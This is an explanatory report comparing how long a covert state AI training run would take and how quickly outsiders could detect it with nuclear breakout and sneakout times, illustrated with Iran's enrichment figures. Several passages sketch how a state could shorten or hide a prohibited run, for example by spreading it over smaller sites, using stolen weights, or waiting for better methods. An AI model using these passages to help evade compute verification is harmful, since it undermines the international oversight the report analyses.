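# Detection windows for covert AI training compared with nuclear breakout times

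## What is being compared: time to finish, to detect and to respond

A covert AI training run is one hidden from governments or inspectors who would want to stop it or at least know about it. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of training runs. Any such cap raises the question of whether a state could finish a secret run before anyone could stop it. Nuclear arms control has dealt with a similar question for decades. Analysts estimate how fast a country could make the material for a bomb, and past weapons programs give some idea of how long outsiders take to find a secret effort.

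The answer depends on three lengths of time. *Completion time* runs from a stated starting point until the effort reaches its goal: bomb material in the nuclear case, a trained model in the AI case. *Detection time* runs from that same starting point until an outside government or inspectorate has good evidence of the effort. *Response time* runs from detection until someone acts to stop, delay or punish it. Completion time itself has two parts, the preparation and the run. A covert effort succeeds if

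preparation + run < detection + response

with a single starting date for both sides. Put differently, outsiders have to find the effort before completion time minus response time, and that period is the *detection window*. If a project needs six months and a response needs four, a discovery in month three comes too late. Punishment after the finish may deter the next violator, but it does not undo the model.

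"Good evidence" takes longer to get than suspicion. In The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, the security analyst Thomas Saether divides the job of destroying a hidden nuclear plant into detecting it, characterizing it and neutralizing it. A government that has noticed an odd building still has to work out what happens inside. Saether adds that intelligence agencies prefer not to reveal a site they have found, so that its owner does not add air defenses or build another site. The public can therefore learn of a program long after it was detected.

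### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a state has already installed its chips. It needs one month to set them up and four months for the training run. Outsiders need eight months to find the project and another four to act. The state finishes in month five, but outsiders don't respond until month twelve.

The clock could also start when the state breaks ground on a new data center, with construction assumed to take eighteen months. The outcome then depends on whether anyone notices the building site.

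| Starting point (all figures in months) | Completion | Detection | Response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips installed | 5 | 8 | 4 | State finishes 7 months before the response |
| Ground broken, outsiders find the site during construction | 23 | 8 | 4 | Response comes 11 months before the finish |
| Ground broken, outsiders find nothing until the chips are running | 23 | 26 | 4 | State finishes 7 months before the response |

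Starting the clock eighteen months earlier, when construction begins, doesn't change the answer by itself, because it adds the same eighteen months to the time to finish and to the time to detect and respond. The answer reverses only if outsiders can see signs of construction and do notice them. A claim that training is "too fast to catch" should therefore state when the clock starts and who is assumed to have been watching before the run began.

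*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that lets existing AI chips stay in use under monitoring. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a long halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. They acknowledge the worry that this approach makes "breakout time" too short, because a country that decided to break the treaty would already have the chips, but they don't estimate how short it would be. If the world instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

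### What a training run is

A current AI model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The model makes a prediction from a piece of data, then software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a broad body of data, then adapt the model to particular tasks and behavior in post-training.

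Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which AI chips carry out in parallel. A large run divides the work among thousands of chips that have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them together in a data center, which supplies electricity, cooling and fast network links. The same chips are also used for research and for running finished models for customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

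The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, equal to that of one Nvidia H100 data-center chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The unit makes different chips comparable. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent, and converts the roughly 800,000 AI chips that Huawei produced in 2025 into about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it leaves out differences in memory and networking, and the ratio can change with the number format.

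The two units together give the length of a run:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × speed of one H100 × share of that speed achieved)

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of power, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed (a plausible round figure), they perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above that size. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to perform as many operations. Their limit on unmonitored chips works by making a prohibited run too slow to be worth trying.

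The largest training runs are much bigger than 10²⁴ FLOP and can take months, but big developers have far more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimates that one million could support dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A state with fleets of that size could hide a sizeable run on a small fraction of its chips.

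### Enrichment and the significant quantity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A plant converts the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. The enriched gas then passes through more centrifuges in a chain called a cascade. Fuel for power reactors is typically around 4 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. The other main bomb material, plutonium, forms in reactor fuel, and a separate chemical plant has to extract it.

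Nuclear breakout estimates measure the time needed to obtain a *significant quantity* of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines this as the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched below 20 percent, which needs further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the smallest masses that can explode. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) gives the uranium figure as about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade metal, which contains roughly the same 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

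AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose their 10²⁴ FLOP limit to be cautious. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given capability has also fallen about threefold each year as methods improved. If that continues, a run that takes a year on a fixed set of chips would take about four months a year later, whereas the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb would stay the same.

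### Breakout and sneakout

*Breakout time* is the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from the stocks and plants it already has. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it above a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. "Breakout" alone has a broader meaning, close to the success condition above. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes it as reaching weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it. Breakout time doesn't include the time other states need to detect the effort and respond.

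A worked case in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* shows how such numbers are calculated. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU. A set of cascades rated at 6,000 SWU a year, using 17.7 SWU for each kilogram of 90 percent uranium, would produce 338 kilograms a year. That is about twelve significant quantities, each roughly a bomb's worth, or one a month. The work per kilogram is this low only because the uranium going in is already well enriched. Starting from natural uranium, the standard formula gives roughly 190 SWU per kilogram (if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235), and the same machines would need about eleven months to produce one significant quantity. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so a stockpile of partly enriched uranium, like a set of chips already installed, means that much of the preparation is done before the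 breakout period begins.

The breakout calculation assumes that every machine performs perfectly, and it stops before the state has designed or assembled a weapon. Both simplifications make breakout time shorter than the time needed to produce a usable bomb, which gives outsiders some extra time to respond. It is less clear that they have extra time after a training run. A finished model may still need post-training, but Scher and colleagues point out that once a system exists that could cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments have to control its use as well as further training.

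A state can also make bomb material at secret sites instead of declared, inspected ones, which is called *sneakout*. Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014) reported that some saw this as possibly a bigger danger than breakout, since inspectors could visit only Iran's declared nuclear sites. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute describes a mixed route, in which Iran produces low enriched uranium at a known plant and takes it to a smaller, undeclared one for the last stage. The SWU arithmetic explains why the hidden plant could be small.

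Known violators have relied on sneakout rather than breakout. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had brazenly tried to divert declared material under inspectors' eyes. The count leaves out any program that nobody found. Acton argues that breakout is unattractive because the IAEA watches declared material so well, while secret enrichment plants are harder to detect.

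*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between declared and undeclared uses of large amounts of computing power, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months. Undeclared use can happen in a hidden data center, which resembles sneakout. It can also happen in a known data center, where the nuclear terms fit badly because nothing has to leave the building and chips that ran a chatbot last week can train a prohibited model this week. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but to check past computation they need logs, meters or some other trace of what the chips did.

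### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA has set targets for how soon it should detect a diversion, meaning the removal of declared nuclear material for weapons or unknown purposes. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary lists a target for each class of material, along with estimates of how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Timeliness goal | Estimated conversion time |
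| --- | --- | --- |
| Unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or high enriched uranium | One month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent fuel | Three months | 1–3 months |
| Indirect-use material, such as low enriched or natural uranium | One year | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the secret facilities it needs, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, so preparation time is zero in the success condition. The IAEA may use longer goals for detection time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

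Even so, the goals are not especially strict. Someone who diverts bomb-grade metal could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month goal. For the other two classes, the goal is as long as the slowest estimated conversion, so detection on the last permitted day would leave no time to respond. The goals also apply only to declared material, so they set no deadline for finding a secret plant, which is the route Acton's six countries took.

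The 2022 edition no longer lists the three goals among its safeguards concepts. It describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb, which is a planning allowance and not a measure of how long detection took. It also refers to performance targets that the IAEA sets for individual states. Despite these limits, the IAEA's goals are the only official detection windows in either field.

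### No binding limit on training

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. At a September summit that produced no major breakthroughs, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that agreement does not restrict what either country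 may train.

A state that secretly trained a model today would therefore at most be defying a rival's warnings, and no inspectorate would have the job of catching it. The AI side of the comparison relies on proposals, models and partial evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals, but only on technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, though many of the tools they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. There is also no known case from which to measure a detection time. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet.

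## How long a frontier training run takes

The largest training runs of known length took about three months. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, compiled run lengths for Epoch AI, and the list now covers models published between 2010 and July 2025. These are some of the language models in Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Days |
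| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
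| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 took the longest to train, although neither was a very large run for its time. GPT-4 used more than five times as much computation as Falcon-180B but took about half as long, because OpenAI had much more computing power. A secret project with a limited supply of chips would probably have computing power closer to that used for Falcon-180B than to OpenAI's.

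Epoch AI studied 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation, and the rest came from more and faster chips.

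The largest runs in the table don't show that growth after 2023. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, but its training took five days less. If run length had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4 onward, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. The trend holds over the whole period, but it is an unreliable way to predict how long the next record run will take.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

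Few run lengths are published for newer models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases with public weights. Only two met the audit's requirements for reporting development time, and only two met those for reporting the computation used in the final run. Others gave partial figures, such as chip-hours without enough detail about the training stage. The audit didn't cover the leading American models whose weights are secret.

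The largest companies reveal only fragments about their training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a secondhand account from a Chinese gaming site that gives no duration. Elon Musk said in July 2026 that xAI would finish the initial training of a new Grok model the following week, but IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) noted that xAI had published no training details.

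The most useful recent record, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), covers a much smaller run. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained an open model with 32 billion weights on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model. Pre-training and two short follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, including restarts after crashes. The team used only half the cluster for the first nine and a half days.

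### An economic limit of about nine months

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains that training for several years, though possible in principle, would usually be a mistake. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake the earlier run.

Their argument starts with a developer who has a fixed budget and wants as much computation as possible by a deadline T. The developer buys chips at time S and trains until T. If the computing speed that the budget can buy grows at a continuous rate g, the total is

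computation = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the speed that the budget buys today. A later start makes the first factor, H₀ × e^(gS), larger and the remaining time, T − S, smaller. To find the best start, set the derivative with respect to S to zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

If speed improves by a fraction g per month, the best run length is 1/g months. Delaying the start by a month raises the speed by a fraction g but shortens the run by a month, so delay helps only while the run is longer than 1/g months.

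Better algorithms work the same way as better chips, since they get more out of each operation. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is worth a factor of 3 a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of those factors:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in the inputs, the 90 percent interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier training runs kept getting longer by a factor of 1.4 each year, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

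Suppose the deadline is 18 months away. A developer who starts at once gets 18 months of training at today's effective speed. A developer who waits 9.4 months has 8.6 months left but trains about three times as fast, which is equivalent to nearly 26 months at today's speed. Waiting 15 months is too long, because the remaining three months are equivalent to only about 17 months at today's speed.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated 14 to 15 months. They used almost the same rate of hardware progress as the newer estimate but assumed that algorithms improved by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, a figure taken largely from image recognition. They suspected this was too low, and the newer figure of 3 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates.

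If only hardware improves, the limit is 3.6 years. If budgets also grow quickly and the developer can't add chips during a run, waiting becomes more attractive and the limit falls to 6.5 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer with a growing budget adds new chips during the run but keeps the algorithms chosen at the start, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

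Past runs are more consistent with the ceiling than with the reasoning behind it. New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer who waits three months often gets no better hardware. Developers also reuse their chips after a run, which makes buying late less wasteful than the calculation implies. In 95 training runs up to 2023 with enough data to check, the average chip was about two and a half years behind the best available, and developers could usually have obtained more computation per dollar by training longer. Some developers said they didn't plan around future hardware, because they couldn't predict it.

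Nine months is a plausible ceiling for a commercial run, but companies don't appear to choose run lengths by the calculation behind that figure. In practice they seem to weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it late. Longer runs are technically possible. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, for 296 days, according to Epoch AI's table.

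### Calculating the length of a run

For a covert project, it is more useful to calculate how long a particular run would take on a particular set of chips, which is the run's total FLOP divided by the number of useful operations the chips perform each second. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second at 40 percent utilization, which means it achieves 40 percent of its rated speed.

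The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer models may well have needed more. With 100,000 H100s, a run of that size takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

With 10,000 H100s it takes about four years.

These results agree reasonably well with what people in the industry say. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI estimated a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 200,000 chips would finish in 145 days. The same article reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Given Epoch AI's figure for the total computation, those chips ran at about 33 percent utilization.

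Forty percent of the rated speed is somewhat generous. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a small European model, reports 21 percent during pre-training, 14 percent during training on long texts and 8 percent in another late stage. Pre-training took 23 days on up to 512 A100s. The formula gives 19 days if all 512 chips run from the start, and the actual run took longer because the cluster was still growing for part of it. For Olmo 3, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 30 percent of the rated speed, including time lost to crashes.

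At 20 percent utilization, all the training times above double, so the run on 100,000 chips takes nine and a half months instead of five. A secret project might have trouble reaching 40 percent if it has to combine different kinds of chips or can't call the manufacturer for help. This uncertainty matters less than the number of chips, which can change the training time by a factor of ten or more.

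### Which run counts as a violation

Proposed international limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that name a size above which training would be prohibited. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, runs of these sizes would take the following times:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Who would set the limit there | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
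| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | None of the four | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A state with 10,000 hidden chips could break the strictest proposed rule in a few days, but it would need eight years to break either of the two loosest. Estimates of how long a covert run takes can therefore range from days to years for the same cluster, depending on the rule.

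The strictest limit isn't necessarily the easiest to defeat. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP produces something like Olmo 3, which a nonprofit published for anyone to download. A state that wants a model on the scale of Grok 4 needs four years on 10,000 chips under any limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the state is in violation for almost all of that time, and an inspector who finds the cluster running doesn't need to prove how large the run will become. The same run would be lawful from beginning to end under a limit of 10²⁷, unless another rule covered it.

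Miotti and colleagues would also cap computing speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to rated speed, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Anyone trying to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a few months would first have to assemble a prohibited cluster, so the violation would begin before the training did. Both proposals would require a license for smaller runs, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP.

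Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Ten thousand H100s would pass it in about seven hours at the same utilization. A state that already has a capable model's weights, perhaps because someone published or stole them, can skip pre-training, so its completion time may be very short.

### Before and after the run

The training run is only part of the time a project takes to complete. If the state doesn't have a suitable data center, it has to build or convert one, obtain the chips and connect them, and the whole secret project may take years. Once the cluster works, the developers have to find out which data, settings and model design to use, mostly by training smaller models.

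These experiments use more chip time than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that final runs made up about 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

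As a rough illustration, suppose a state's only chips are 100,000 H100s, and it does all its research on them before a 145-day final run. If the final run takes 22.6 percent of the total chip time, as at MiniMax, the project takes about 21 months. With OpenAI's share, it takes about four years. These figures are high for a single model, since OpenAI's spending covers several models and research that didn't lead to any. A state could also do many of the experiments openly before the agreement, or keep each one below the prohibited size.

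A state could also copy leading developers. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments, because they can learn from publications and rumors or train on the output of leading models. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive. Even so, a state that repeats a known method has an obvious advantage over the company that had to discover it.

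Estimates of the effect of a delay also suggest that research matters more than any single run. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The result applies to a company with many other uses for its chips, and a six-week interruption would set back a secret project built around one run much more.

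Technical trouble can also add time. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, engineers could rarely keep the run going for more than a day or two before a failure needed their attention, according to the logbook cited by Sevilla and colleagues. Software work can take longer than training. Musk said that xAI had spent about six to eight months rewriting its programs for training and running models, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The company had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and had still not released it in December.

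After pre-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. For Olmo 3, this took about nine days, during which Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings. They later added 21 days of reinforcement learning to produce a better version. xAI's base model for Grok 4.5 finished pre-training by May 2026, and IT之家 described Grok 4.5 as the existing model in mid-July. The remaining work therefore took at most about two and a half months.

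Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating attempts instead of learning from them. Denain and Wu assume that utilization is no higher than about 20 percent, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. A plan based only on pre-training computation will therefore underestimate how long training takes, especially if the state wants a model that can carry out long tasks. However, a state may save some time because it doesn't need to prepare its model for sale to millions of customers.

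### Better algorithms make the same capability cheaper

All the times so far hold the size of the run fixed, but the run needed for a given capability shrinks as methods improve. At Epoch AI's central estimate of a threefold improvement a year, what takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ three years from now. On 10,000 H100s, the time falls as follows:

| Start of run | If methods improve 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
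| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| In one year | 2 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| In two years | 12 months | 5 months | 40 days |
| In three years | 6 months | 54 days | 7 days |

The range of 2 to 6 is Epoch AI's uncertainty interval. Depending on where in that range the true value falls, a run could last anywhere from a week to half a year, so forecasts of detection windows several years ahead can't be precise.

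A fixed limit on FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year, and governments would have to keep lowering it to cover the same capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better hardware fits the same computation into a smaller building, and that methods of training over slow connections let developers spread it over several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google and OpenAI have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Smaller sites are harder to find, and a site with 10,000 H100s is already near the lower end of what satellite images reliably reveal.

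A state that wants to keep up with open competitors doesn't benefit in the same way. Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the computation needed to match them rises faster than better methods reduce it. The table matters most under an agreement that stops everyone else, because a model equal to today's best would then be a large advantage.

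### Why the nine-month limit need not bind a state

Epoch AI's limit applies to a developer who wants the most computation for the money by a certain date. A state may not care about the cost, and it faces less market pressure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If an agreement has stopped a state's rivals, the state can let a run go on for two years and still come first.

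The state may also be unable to buy better chips. The calculation would then include only algorithmic progress, and the limit would rise from 8.6 to 10.9 months (1 / ln 3 years). If an agreement also restricted research, so that methods improved by only 1.5 times a year, the limit would be about two and a half years.

A secret project also has a reason to train faster, because each additional month gives outsiders another chance to find it. Using more chips shortens the run, but the developer has to obtain them and supply more electricity and cooling. The best length for a secret run therefore depends on whether the size of the site or the time it operates is more likely to expose it. Epoch AI's calculation doesn't account for either risk.

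Waiting can still help a state that only wants to reach a fixed capability as early as possible. With training methods improving threefold a year, a month's delay shortens the run by more than a month as long as the run would take more than 10.9 months. A state with 10,000 H100s that would need four years to train a model like Grok 4 could finish in 27 months by waiting 16 months for better methods and then training for 11. This works only if it can learn the new methods from open publications, spies or its own research. During the first 16 months its chips could do permitted work or sit in storage, so outsiders looking for a prohibited training run would have 11 months to catch it instead of four years.

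## Iran's breakout time before and after the 2025 strikes

In early June 2025, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a week, whereas the largest AI training runs of known length took about three months. Iran needed so little time because it had already done almost all of the enrichment work. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants later that month, and later estimates of its breakout time have been longer and much less certain.

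### How analysts calculate breakout time

Estimating breakout time requires knowing the stock of uranium at each enrichment level, the number and type of centrifuges, and the separative work needed to turn the stock into weapons-grade uranium. While IAEA inspectors had access to Iran's plants, the agency reported on the stocks and centrifuges every quarter. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) used the agency's figures for February 2025. Iran then had 275 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, 607 kilograms up to 20 percent and 3,655 kilograms up to 5 percent. About 16,900 centrifuges were enriching uranium, with a combined capacity of roughly 43,800 separative work units (SWU) a year.

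Breakout time depends heavily on the type of centrifuge. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, delivers about 0.8 separative work units (SWU) a year according to Iran Watch, while Albright and colleagues give a figure of 5 SWU a year for the newer IR-6.

Enrichment splits the uranium going in, the feed, into a product and a waste stream called tails. Let F and T be the kilograms of feed and tails for each kilogram of product, and x the share of uranium-235 in each. Then

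F = (x of product − x of tails) ÷ (x of feed − x of tails), and T = F − 1

SWU = V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to purity in either one. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. With tails of 0.3 percent, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium requires 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails:

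1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

With 60 percent uranium as feed and tails of 20 percent, the same kilogram requires only 1.75 kilograms of feed:

1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081 ≈ 2.2 SWU

The choice of tails explains a small part of this difference. Leaving 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste saves work but uses more feed. Lowering the tails to 0.3 percent raises the work for the last step to 4.5 SWU per kilogram. Either way, the last step takes only 1 to 2.5 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade from natural uranium. Albright and colleagues therefore describe 60 percent uranium as 99 percent of the way to weapons grade.

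The time depends on the machines. In February 2025 Iran had ten cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, 1,660 machines in all, in its underground plant at Fordow. At 5 SWU each they could do 8,300 SWU a year, or about 23 a day. For 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, the formula gives the following times:

| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time at Fordow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,500 kg | 4,800 SWU | 7 months |
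| 4.5% uranium | 0.3% | 530 kg | 1,500 SWU | 66 days |
| 20% uranium | 0.3% | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 20 days |
| 60% uranium | 0.3% | 38 kg | 113 SWU | 5 days |
| 60% uranium | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 2.5 days |

Albright and colleagues count 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as one bomb's worth, slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity. They estimated that Fordow, with tails of 5 percent, could turn the whole 60 percent stock into 174 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for seven bombs, in a little over three weeks, and the formula gives 24 days. They estimated that the first 25 kilograms would take less than a week. The formula gives three to four days, so their figure leaves a few days for changing over the cascades.

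With enough centrifuges, a country can break out quickly even without a large stock of enriched uranium. If all the centrifuges then enriching uranium in Iran had started from natural uranium, they would have needed about 40 days to produce enough for one bomb. Iran's stock cut that to a few days and meant a much smaller plant would be enough.

### Estimates from 2013 to June 2025

By the summer of 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,300 of more advanced types. It held about 9,700 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 percent and 370 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent (Iran Watch, *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2023). The official American estimate that year was that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). The Institute for Science and International Security,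 a Washington research group, estimated 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all its near-20 percent uranium (IBTimes UK, *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*). The institute's estimate was close to the theoretical minimum, since 18,000 IR-1s working perfectly on 4.5 percent uranium would need about 38 days.

The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. US officials said this raised the breakout time to one year. The permitted centrifuges could do about 4,000 SWU a year, so starting from natural uranium, they would need 14 months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Using the permitted stock first would cut that to between 10 and 12 months, which is consistent with the officials' estimate.

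Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, abandoned all limits on enrichment in January 2020 and started producing 60 percent uranium in April 2021. *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) estimated that by June 2022 Iran had enough 60 percent uranium to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. Fifteen months later, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported a 12-day estimate from the same institute. The second figure is longer because it measures something different, not because Iran had lost ground. The zero refers to a cruder bomb made from about 40 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, while the 12 days is the time needed to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

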